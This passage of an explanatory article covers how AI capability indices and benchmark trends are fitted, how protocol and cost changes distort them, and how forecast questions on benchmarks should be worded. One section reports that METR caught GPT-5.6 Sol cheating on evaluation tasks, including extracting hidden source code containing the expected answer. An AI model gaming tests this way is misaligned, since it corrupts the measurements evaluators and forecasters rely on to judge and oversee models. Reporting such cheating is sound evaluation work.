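C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they would have provided little overlap.

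The data can't determine the zero point or the unit of the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling all of them while halving the slopes. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Their method also attributes the effects of protocol differences to the models. They note that the external scores they collected generally come from different scaffolds, so a model with a better scaffold looks more capable.

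Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales some scores to remove differences between tests:

rescaled score = (score − guessing score) / (maximum possible score − guessing score)

Correcting for guessing turns 70% on a four-option test into 60%. Because 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the old FrontierMath had errors, Epoch AI treats 57% as the maximum, and 28.5% becomes 50%. When a model has scores on both the old and new versions, the fit uses only the new one. No model therefore links the two versions directly, so they are connected through models' scores on other benchmarks.

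### One test-taker per effort setting

In late August 2026, an outside team rebuilt the Epoch index with each effort setting as a separate test-taker. Four effort settings of Claude Fable 5 share one value under Epoch AI's highest-score rule, but each has its own in the rebuild. Analysts can therefore compare models at a chosen setting or measure how much ability a higher setting adds. The rebuild also includes nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts.

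Estimating a single ability for each test-taker didn't fit the data well, because most people solve abstract puzzles easily but score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The team therefore estimated four abilities, which it called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and legacy question answering. The weight on each ability varies by benchmark.

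Treating each setting as a separate test-taker makes the data sparser. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. The software found several different solutions that fitted equally well, so the team assumed that expert groups are at least as good as less skilled ones, and that each new release in a model family is likely to be better than the last, with a larger expected improvement after a longer gap. The team did not assume that a higher effort setting is better than a lower one.

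Even with these assumptions, four of ten fitting runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, so the forecast dates for models to surpass those groups moved by months or years. The results for the leading models did not change.

The assumption that new models improve is a problem for anyone using the index to measure progress, because it produces part of a new model's estimated improvement when that model has few scores. The data can outweigh this assumption, and the rebuild predicted left-out scores better with the two assumptions than without them. But an analyst testing whether progress has slowed should check how the result changes without the assumption that new models improve.

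Effort settings also cover only one part of the protocol, so differences in voting, tools or scaffold remain mixed with ability. Like the original, the rebuild used final benchmark scores, so it could not show whether individual questions behaved differently at different settings.

Linking two sources through shared models also assumes that each model has the same ability in both. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption for 22 models with MMLU results in both the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM. The Open LLM Leaderboard compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, while HELM grades the answers a model writes. The paper says its records can't confirm the assumption, since a model name may refer to different versions in the two collections.

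*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting item response models to benchmark data simulated under 18,000 conditions. The traditional methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few AI models or their abilities were unevenly spread, as they often are when several developers release similar models.

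A fitted scale can also shift without any new tests. METR estimates time horizons by fitting curves to its results. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but earlier models' by less, which changed the slope of the series. METR says its results are becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models complete most of its tasks.

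Epoch AI's staff page for Alexander Barry lists a report dated 4 November 2026 on moving the official index to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each ability. Better uncertainty estimates will help readers judge small gaps between AI models, but the ranges will not include error from protocol differences unless the Bayesian model has a term for it.

### Splitting the series

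If none of these methods is possible, the curator can end the old series at the change and start a new one. The chart should show a gap labeled with the date and what changed. Readers can then compare the slopes on either side without treating the step between them as progress. Each slope is still reliable if the protocol shifts the scores of all models on that side by about the same amount in log-odds.

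This method needs very little data, but it loses the most information. It can't measure how much models improved at the break, which may be the point of most interest, and each part may have too few scores to estimate a useful slope.

When METR changed its tests, it kept the old time-horizon estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, marked them on the chart, and joined them to the new estimates for later models. The doubling time of the joined series was 196 days, the same as before. METR also reported the trend since 2023 separately, because it had estimates from both versions of the tests for that period. The joined trend assumes that the three oldest estimates would not have changed under the new tests. If they had fallen as GPT-4's did, the doubling time would be shorter.

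### Retired models, leaked questions and cost

Curators can avoid some of the losses from retired models by testing them before they disappear. METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks before the models became unavailable, although it had to use the old software. Open-weight models are safer anchors because anyone with a copy can keep running them. Costa recommends re-testing a fixed panel of them at intervals. But open models may be weaker than the leading closed ones, and the panel helps only if curators test it from the start. None of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample had a METR time horizon.

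Re-running old and new models under one protocol doesn't remove any advantage newer models may have from training on leaked questions. Leaks can also distort a link factor. A model gives a memorised answer nearly every time, so voting adds almost nothing, and an anchor that has memorised many answers will make the voting effect look too small. With web access, even an old model may find leaked answers during the test.

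A new set of private questions solves the problem for later models, but their scores are again not directly comparable with earlier ones. The curator then has to run anchor models on both sets, and if an anchor is a hosted model, the curator must send the private questions to the company that runs it.

Re-runs add up quickly for agents. The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues took 23,880 runs for only six models. A curator with 20 old models could cut the work by four fifths by re-running only four as anchors.

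The same batch of answers can give both the single-answer score and the voting score needed to link the two protocols. Sampling 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond produces 12,672 answers per anchor model.

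## Testing a suspected break: faster progress since 2024

The most disputed break in AI score series is a speed-up that began in 2024. Running anchor models under both protocols would help to settle the dispute, but few such runs exist. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so evaluators began to record scores from much longer answers at about the time the trends became steeper. The speed-up may reflect faster improvement in the models, more computation per answer, or both.

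### How large the speed-up is

To look for a break in its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the best fit.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
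| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Epoch AI rounds the ratio to a "90% acceleration". For METR's time horizons, it found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

The statistical evidence for a bend in the index is fairly strong. Epoch AI resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better than a single straight line in 90% of the samples on the AIC criterion and in about 80% on the stricter BIC. Epoch's fit statistics imply an F of about 10 for the change in slope. This exceeds the threshold of 8.85 given earlier for a single coefficient at an unknown date, but that threshold assumes a much longer series.

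One of the 17 records also appears to have the wrong date. The table behind the analysis has a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 132.3 points and a date of 24 May 2024. A later table from Epoch AI lists the May version at 127.2 points and the September version at 132.7, so the earlier analysis seems to have credited the September score to May. Without that entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have set a record in June 2024 with 130.0 points. Refitting the lines with this change moves the bend to about 13 May and gives slopes of 8.2 and 16.3 points a year. Progress still speeds up, but the date of the bend is clearly imprecise.

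Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four series: the index, METR's time horizons, an index of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test. It fitted each curve to the early scores, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added a score and repeated. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted the first three series best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up.

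In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the two trend lines for the index. It classed every model up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. Scores rose by 14 points a year across the 13 reasoning models that set records, and by 6 points a year across the 10 non-reasoning ones. When the first reasoning models were released on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The reasoning line has been roughly straight since then, so progress on the index sped up once and has not kept accelerating.

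### The case that models improved faster

Developers have to train models to reason at greater length. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. To measure the gain from reasoning training, Epoch fitted a curve of score against training compute for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute a non-reasoning model would need to match o1. On GPQA-Diamond, it would need about nine times as much as GPT-4o had used. Estimates across several models and three benchmarks centred on about ten times, but ranged from 1 to 100 times.

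The gains were also broad. Of the benchmarks on which Epoch AI could compare reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, only about 10% showed essentially no improvement. On this view, the score with long reasoning is the right one to record, because long reasoning is part of what the model can do and is how people use it.

A second argument concerns task size. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a longer task takes a person more hours, so a model should also need more tokens for it. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and a model completes one-hour tasks for $3 each. A year later, a new model completes ten-hour tasks for $30 each. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but it is still 3% of the human cost. Redwood Research would count that as progress, and call it "inference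 scaling" only if the percentage had risen.

### The case that tokens bought the gains

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI policy, argued the opposite in October 2025 in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every user, but long reasoning adds a cost each time a model answers. Each equal gain in score also tends to require multiplying the number of tokens, so each gain costs more than the last.

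Score gains from using more tokens per answer are real, but the trend may not continue. Developers could raise token use quickly at first because models had been using so few, but they can't keep multiplying it once an answer costs about as much as a person's work. A forecaster who extends the steeper line assumes that spending will keep growing at the same rate.

Ord applies the argument to METR's time horizons. If the tasks that agents can complete become three times longer each year and the cost also triples, the cost of agents relative to people stays the same. If the cost grows faster, part of the trend comes from "more and more lavish expenditure on compute". According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, Ord concluded that much of the progress on such benchmarks is misleading for this reason.

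The two sides partly disagree about which series to read. Ord's objection is about how fast scores rise for a given budget, not about the rise in the best result anyone can get. The four checks below mostly test progress at a given budget.

### Was there a protocol change in April 2024?

No known change in evaluation practice coincides with the bend in the index. Reasoning models, which brought the large change in tokens per answer, arrived in September 2024, after the end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the bend. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, makes the same point about time horizons. It dates the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend.

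The objection is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet, and such a fit cannot show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, the best-fitting bend would come before September, so that the steeper line could reach the new level. Epoch AI also dates the change in METR's series to October 2024, more than half a year later than the forum post does.

The non-reasoning models provide better evidence of an early start. In the September 2026 version of the index, GPT-4 (March 2023) has 126.2 points, Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) has 126.5 and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) has 137.6. Their trend of 6 points a year averages a flat first year and a gain of 11 points in the second, not far below the reasoning models' 14 points a year. Built-in reasoning can't explain that gain. The flat first year is less certain, because the 90% intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus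 are nine and seven points wide, and GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead of its time.

Effort settings probably explain little of the difference either. Epoch AI's table lists the index scores of o1, o3 and GPT-5 at high effort, in line with its rule of keeping each model's highest score. The METR values in the same data come from medium effort, yet METR's series sped up too. However, models at medium effort still do far more reasoning than any model did in 2023.

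### One model with short and long reasoning

The closest thing to an anchor model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. Ord and Epoch AI both compared it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assume it was built on.

Epoch AI measured the gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking as a multiple of training compute. About half of the gain came from switching models with thinking off, and the other half came from turning thinking on. But even with thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the first half also came from longer answers.

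Ord corrected for this by comparing the models at equal output length. He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through them, and measured how far 3.5 Sonnet fell below the line. He attributed that gap to training and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
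|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The trend can't stay a straight line, since scores can't pass 100%, but Ord found that fitting a curve instead still left the training gain well below the other gain. He adds that if 3.7 Sonnet had started from a better model than 3.5 Sonnet, the part due to reasoning training would be even smaller.

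The table measures the protocol effect only on the newer model. Measuring it on 3.5 Sonnet would require making that model reason up to 30 times longer, which it has no setting for. Longer reasoning would probably help 3.5 Sonnet much less, since Ord himself says reinforcement learning taught 3.7 Sonnet to use it productively. Most of the 34 points on MATH would then count as model effect. The same problem arose with Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU.

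This comparison also covers only one pair of models from one developer, released four months apart. It can help explain the jump when reasoning models appeared, but not their faster progress since then. In the AI Security Institute's runs, newer reasoning models solved more tasks at the same token budget, so larger budgets can't account for all of that progress. But those runs include no models from before the suspected break.

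### The trend at fixed cost

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to hold spending constant. They multiplied the token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs by the lowest token prices that Artificial Analysis listed at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. Where Epoch AI had averaged several runs, they counted the cost of one. If a model's price changed, they added the model again as a new data point, so their 138 points on GPQA-Diamond come from 93 models.

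They then estimated the yearly gain in log-odds with and without a term for cost, as in the previous section's regression, for three groups: all models, cost-efficient models (those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price), and record models. The table gives each estimate with its standard error. AIME here means a mock version of the contest.

| Benchmark and group | Data points | Gain per year | Gain per year at fixed cost |
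|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, cost-efficient | 53 | 1.30 ± 0.22 | 0.68 ± 0.06 |
| GPQA-Diamond, records | 7 | 1.00 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.10 |
| GPQA-Diamond, all | 138 | 0.96 ± 0.13 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| AIME, cost-efficient | 42 | 2.60 ± 0.63 | 2.20 ± 0.21 |
| AIME, records | 5 | 2.50 ± 0.52 | 3.30 ± 0.79 |
| AIME, all | 109 | 2.60 ± 0.34 | 2.00 ± 0.12 |
| SWE-bench Verified, cost-efficient | 13 | 1.10 ± 0.57 | 0.89 ± 0.33 |
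| SWE-bench Verified, records | 5 | 1.00 ± 0.20 | 0.77 ± 0.14 |
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 21 | 0.83 ± 0.50 | 0.81 ± 0.43 |

Among cost-efficient models, holding cost fixed removes 48% of the yearly gain on GPQA-Diamond, 15% on AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. The reason for the difference follows from a property of such regressions:

drop in yearly gain = g × yearly rise in log₁₀ cost

Let g be the gain from a tenfold increase in cost. On GPQA-Diamond, g is 0.57, so a drop of 0.62 implies that costs in this group rose about twelvefold a year (1.09 on the log scale). On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, g is larger (1.5 and 0.73), but costs only about doubled each year. GPQA-Diamond therefore has the largest drop because the cost of running it grew fastest, even though the gain from extra spending was smaller there than on the other two.

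### Why the groups disagree

For the seven record models on GPQA-Diamond, the estimate of g is −0.02, and holding cost fixed changes nothing. Release date alone accounts for 97% of the variation in their scores, which leaves almost nothing for cost to explain. The estimates for the other records are even less reliable, since each comes from fitting three coefficients to five points. On AIME, g is −1.5, which would mean that spending more lowers a score, and holding cost fixed raises the yearly gain from 2.5 to 3.3, but these results are probably noise.

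The cost-efficient group gives steadier estimates, but they measure something different. At every date, the group includes both small, cheap models and large, expensive ones, which differ in more than answer length. A large model costs more per token and usually knows more science, so the regression attributes some of the effect of using a better model to higher spending.

Gundlach and colleagues also report that the record trend on GPQA-Diamond is 48% faster than the cost-adjusted trend. This compares an unadjusted 1.00 for the seven records with an adjusted 0.68 for the cost-efficient group, so part of the difference comes from comparing different groups. The same applies to their smaller figures for AIME (14%) and SWE-bench Verified (12%).

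Even the larger groups contain less information than their size suggests, because the same model can appear several times at different prices with the same score. On SWE-bench Verified, the drop of 0.21 among cost-efficient models is much smaller than the standard error of either estimate, so we can't tell from this data whether cost matters less for those models.

The study also can't test the break, because its price data start in April 2024, the month of the bend in Epoch AI's index. It can estimate how much of the progress since then went along with higher spending, but not whether spending rose more slowly before then, as the argument about tokens requires.

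### What a cost control removes and what it misses

Holding cost fixed can remove real progress from the estimated trend. If a developer trains a model to make good use of ten times as many tokens, its score and cost rise together. The regression then attributes much of the gain to cost, even though an older model with the same budget would not have reached the same score.

Task size, as Redwood Research points out, adds to the problem when a benchmark contains long tasks. In the earlier example, a cap of $3 per task would show no progress beyond one-hour tasks, although the new model does ten times as much work at the same share of the human cost. This defence doesn't help much on GPQA-Diamond, because its questions have not become longer and a model that spends more on them is using more computation for the same work.

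The fixed-cost trend also counts some price cuts as progress, as any series with a dollar budget does. Among cost-efficient models, the price of reaching a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA-Diamond and about twelvefold on AIME, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between providers. A trend at fixed tokens would avoid this problem, but the study did not estimate one.

Another Redwood Research post estimates that current frontier models cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge for METR's tasks at the models' 50% time horizon, and reports that this share has not risen as models improved. The estimate counts only successful runs. If failed runs cost as much, the cost per success at a 50% success rate would be about 6% of the human cost, which is still low. A constant share would mean that higher spending relative to human work did not drive METR's trend. This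 contradicts Ord's conclusion about the same series, and both estimates depend on how each author measured the cost of a run.

### Series with other protocol histories

If changes such as voting, tools or a different scaffold had caused the speed-up, it should not appear in series that kept those parts of the protocol constant. The maths index in Epoch AI's April 2026 report is close to such a series. It uses results on individual questions from Epoch AI's own runs and from MathArena, both of which average the scores of single answers instead of reporting a vote. The maths index also shows the speed-up. The main index is a weaker test because it mixes scores from different scaffolds.

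The maths index doesn't rule out longer reasoning as a cause of the faster progress, because its evaluators allowed reasoning models to use their reasoning. None of the four series kept the number of tokens per answer fixed from 2023 to 2026, which would have been a useful control.

WeirdML V2 comes closest to a constrained protocol. Models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted their progress best. The speed-up may disappear when evaluators limit resources. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of set-up. It also warns that the series has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

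Epoch AI found that reasoning models, despite their longer answers, barely beat the earlier trend on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photo was taken, and on a test of creative writing. Both explanations predict this. Developers had less reason to train for these tasks, because creative writing is hard to mark automatically. Extra thinking also may not help a model recognise a street.

### What the 2026 evidence leaves undecided

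There is good evidence that the best available scores have risen faster since 2024. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, could only suggest a faster trend, and *METR time horizons now 10x/year* says that estimate rested on six data points. The values METR restated in January 2026 support the faster trend. The shape of the rise is less certain. Epoch AI says several accelerating curves predict each series about as well as two straight lines, so it can't give a precise growth rate. The three series that sped up also concentrate on maths and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

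Nobody has shown whether progress at a fixed budget sped up in 2024. Testing this would require token counts or prices for the leading models of 2022 and 2023, and some of those models are no longer available. Evaluators could still run open-weight models from that period at the same token budgets as recent ones. But Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, scores 12.6 points below GPT-4 on the index, so the result might not hold for the leading models.

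It is also unknown how much of the progress since the first reasoning models came from training and how much from using more tokens. Ord calls comparing generations of reasoning models the more important remaining work, and says outsiders can hardly separate the effect of reinforcement learning from a developer's other improvements. New measures of cost may help with future models. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", which estimates how cost-effectively AI agents solve problems. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the early results, from a contest to train a small language model quickly, as underwhelming, and says the newest models could change that.

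## Forecast questions when the protocol may change

Forecasters who extend the faster trend since 2024 also have to guess how evaluators will run future models. A protocol change can affect both the past scores they extrapolate and the rule that decides the outcome.

A question about FrontierMath had both problems. It was part of a survey by the website AI Digest, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Respondents predicted the best score at the end of 2025. The record was 2% when the survey opened and 24% after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024.

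The 24% came from a run by OpenAI, but the final result of 40.7% came from a run by Epoch AI. In its review of the survey, Epoch AI puts its highest score for o3 at 18.7%. The gain over the year was 0.78 log-odds measured from 24% and 1.09 measured from 18.7%. A forecaster who correctly expected a gain of 1.09 but started from OpenAI's figure would have predicted 48.5%.

Epoch AI also changed the protocol before the deadline. On 13 November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

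The median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but partly because errors cancelled. The median of forecasts made before the o3 announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those made after it was about 10% too high.

### One event, two outcomes

Suppose a question written in August 2026 asked whether an AI system would score at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's September results support both yes and no. The table, based on ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's scores and the approximate cost of each run.

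| Effort setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

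Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's preferred set-up than with maximum effort in the standard one. Forecasters had some warning that the scaffold would matter, because five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of keeping a model's reasoning between requests and condensing long histories.

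TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concedes that the outlet's own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Grading rules can have an even larger effect. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its usual scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

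| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

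The Manifold prediction market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* resolves to the longest horizon "as measured by METR", with thresholds from 6 to 50 hours. Sol misses the 12-hour threshold under METR's standard rule but passes every threshold under the other two rules.

A correction can also change the answer to this question. METR first reported 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, according to akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*. On 3 March METR fixed a modelling mistake, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. Manifold's rule allows early resolution once a model passes a threshold, so anyone who applied it between those dates would have resolved the 12-hour and 14-hour answers "yes", although the corrected estimate is below both thresholds.

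The mistake was a penalty on steep curves in the fit of success rate against task length. It made the curves too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered the 80% horizons of nearly all models. Fixing it moved forecasts about the two horizons in opposite directions. If a forecaster extrapolates from Opus 4.6 at METR's doubling time of 131 days, its lower 50% horizon delays the forecast date for every threshold by about 36 days.

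METR also found that other defensible choices could change the record again. Using only the tasks that METR has not published would cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Alternative curves could lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and double 80% horizons.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. A month later, it released a second version of the benchmark, which corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. Scores rose across the board, while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

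One Manifold market on events in 2026 refers only to the top score on Epoch AI's leaderboard, and gives 18.8% as the Tier 4 record in December 2025. In September OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 98% on the corrected set. Because 19 of the 50 problems in the old set had faults, a model that answered every question correctly might have scored only about 62% on it. Whether a model could score "at least 70% on Tier 4" therefore depends on the version.

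### What existing resolution rules specify

AI Digest's 2026 survey has unusually detailed rules. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* reproduces them for one question:

- **Source:** the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026.
- **Revisions:** the latest official scores count. If their meaning changes, the judge may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous.
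- **Samples:** pass@k does not count where it gives the AI an unfair advantage over people.
- **Tools:** allowed, unless they give the AI an unfair advantage, such as internet access that the human participants did not have.
- **Budget:** the AI may not cost more than paying people to do the same work.
- **Judge:** Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Under the budget rule, an AI's score counts only if its run cost no more than a limit that depends on how many questions it solved. Suppose a test has ten questions, which cost $10, $20 and so on up to $100 for people to solve, and an AI solves six. The six cheapest questions cost $210 in total. Each of the four unsolved questions adds $60, the highest of those six costs, so the limit is $450.

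A similar rule for ARC-AGI-3 would probably exclude Astra's 99.9%. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $17.78 per completed game, including a $5 bonus. Astra's run cost roughly $18,800, enough to pay people for more than 1,000 games at that rate, far more than the test contains.

The rules are hard to apply to the Epoch index because Epoch AI keeps each model's highest score without checking it against human costs. The clause on revisions already matters, because the index had 37 benchmarks when the question's author described it and now has 59. How the question resolves therefore depends heavily on the judge. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland explains that he stayed anonymous on the 2025 leaderboard because he made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method.

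Other questions are less specific. Metaculus, a forecasting site, asked "What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?" The title does not identify the evaluator or the scaffold. Bayesian, who creates markets on Manifold, was still undecided in November 2025 between Epoch AI's independent result, which came from a weaker scaffold, and the highest reported score.

If a forecast question counts any reported score, an unverified claim may be enough to resolve it. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Strands scaffold. The official score is 30.16%, and ARC Prize has not verified the Strands claim.

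A forecast question also needs a rule for models measured after its deadline. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* counts models released by 31 August and allows two more months for METR to test them. That may not be enough, since METR warns that it skips some models and publishes only estimates it is confident in.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and top forecasters to forecast METR's 80% horizon. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a starting value of 1.5 hours and median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Panelists who answered in the last three days could therefore start from a value about twice as high as the one others had used.

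The Forecasting Research Institute's question on artificial general intelligence limits the AI's cost to five times that of equivalent human labour. It resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. The question does not depend on any benchmark, but forecasting whether experts will agree that the system exists is not quite the same as forecasting whether it will exist. Critics raised this problem with an earlier question that relied on the panel's future judgement, and the Institute revised its report.

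Some questions in the 2025 AI Digest survey were also hard to resolve. The organisers changed the result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had published its review. The test's maintainers had replaced or altered most of its tasks that July. The final score for RE-Bench covered only five of its seven machine-learning problems. A question about the risk level of AI persuasion had no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework.

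### Drafting a question

The following steps address the problems above.

1. Choose one publisher, one page and one column or label on it. Take the starting value from there too.
2. Specify the scaffold, tools, number of samples, rule for combining them and any limit on tokens or cost. State whether the best effort setting counts.
3. Say what happens if the publisher replaces the questions or the protocol.
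4. Set separate dates for the model's release and for reading the score. Count corrections made before the reading date, and don't resolve early.
5. Decide what happens if the publisher reports no score, only a lower limit, or a value it calls unreliable.
6. Apply the draft to past cases, such as Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ask two people to resolve it independently. If they disagree, revise the wording.

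The loose wording of the ARC-AGI-3 question would be:

> Will an AI system score at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by 31 December 2026?

A tight wording, written for 1 August 2026, could be:

> Will ARC Prize report a verified score of at least 80.0% on the Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-3 for a model released to the public by 31 December 2026? The score must come from ARC Prize's own scaffold, with the same interface for every developer. The model may use any effort setting and has no cost limit, but it gets one run per game and only the scaffold's tools. The judge will read the score on 31 January 2027 and use any corrected value shown then. If ARC Prize changes the games or the scaffold, scores from the new version count only if ARC Prize has re-run Claude Opus 5 on it and the result is within five percentage points of 30.16%. Otherwise, only scores from the old version count. If ARC Prize has tested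 no model released after 1 August 2026 on a version that counts, the question is void.

Astra's 99.9% satisfies the loose wording, but its 62.7% in the Standard harness does not satisfy the tight wording. The clause about Opus 5 uses that model as an anchor, so the question remains valid after a small repair to the test, and a large change to the test can't determine how it resolves.

### How tight the rule should be

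A forecast question with a tight rule can end up depending on a test that nobody runs any more. This would have happened if the question above had specified the old scaffold without a fallback and ARC Prize had then dropped that scaffold, but ARC Prize decided to report both. For forecast questions tied to FrontierMath's old problem set, anyone can still look up the old scores, but they measure performance on faulty problems.

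A loose rule stays resolvable for longer and keeps up with how people use models, but a forecaster can win by guessing which protocol the judge will accept. For example, Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that counting every FrontierMath problem solved by any model in any run would give a score of 57%, while the pooled score from 32 runs of GPT-5 alone appeared to level off below 50%. The best ordinary score at the end of that year was 40.7%.

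For questions about model progress, a tight rule with a fallback is usually better, because a judge can apply it without deciding afterwards what the question meant. Questions about what any system can achieve need broader rules, but should still specify a budget and who verifies the result. In either case, the question writer can add a separate question on whether the publisher will change its protocol, so forecasters don't have to include that judgement in a forecast about models.

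Evidence from 2025 suggests that vague protocols don't ruin every forecast. Epoch AI reports that on the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey, between 70% and 87% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the final result, roughly the 80% expected of well-calibrated intervals. But after the forecasts closed, the judges made some of the choices that affected those results.

### Forecasting the protocol separately

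A forecaster can split the probability of "yes" into two cases:

P(yes) = P(same protocol) × P(yes if same) + P(changed protocol) × P(yes if changed)

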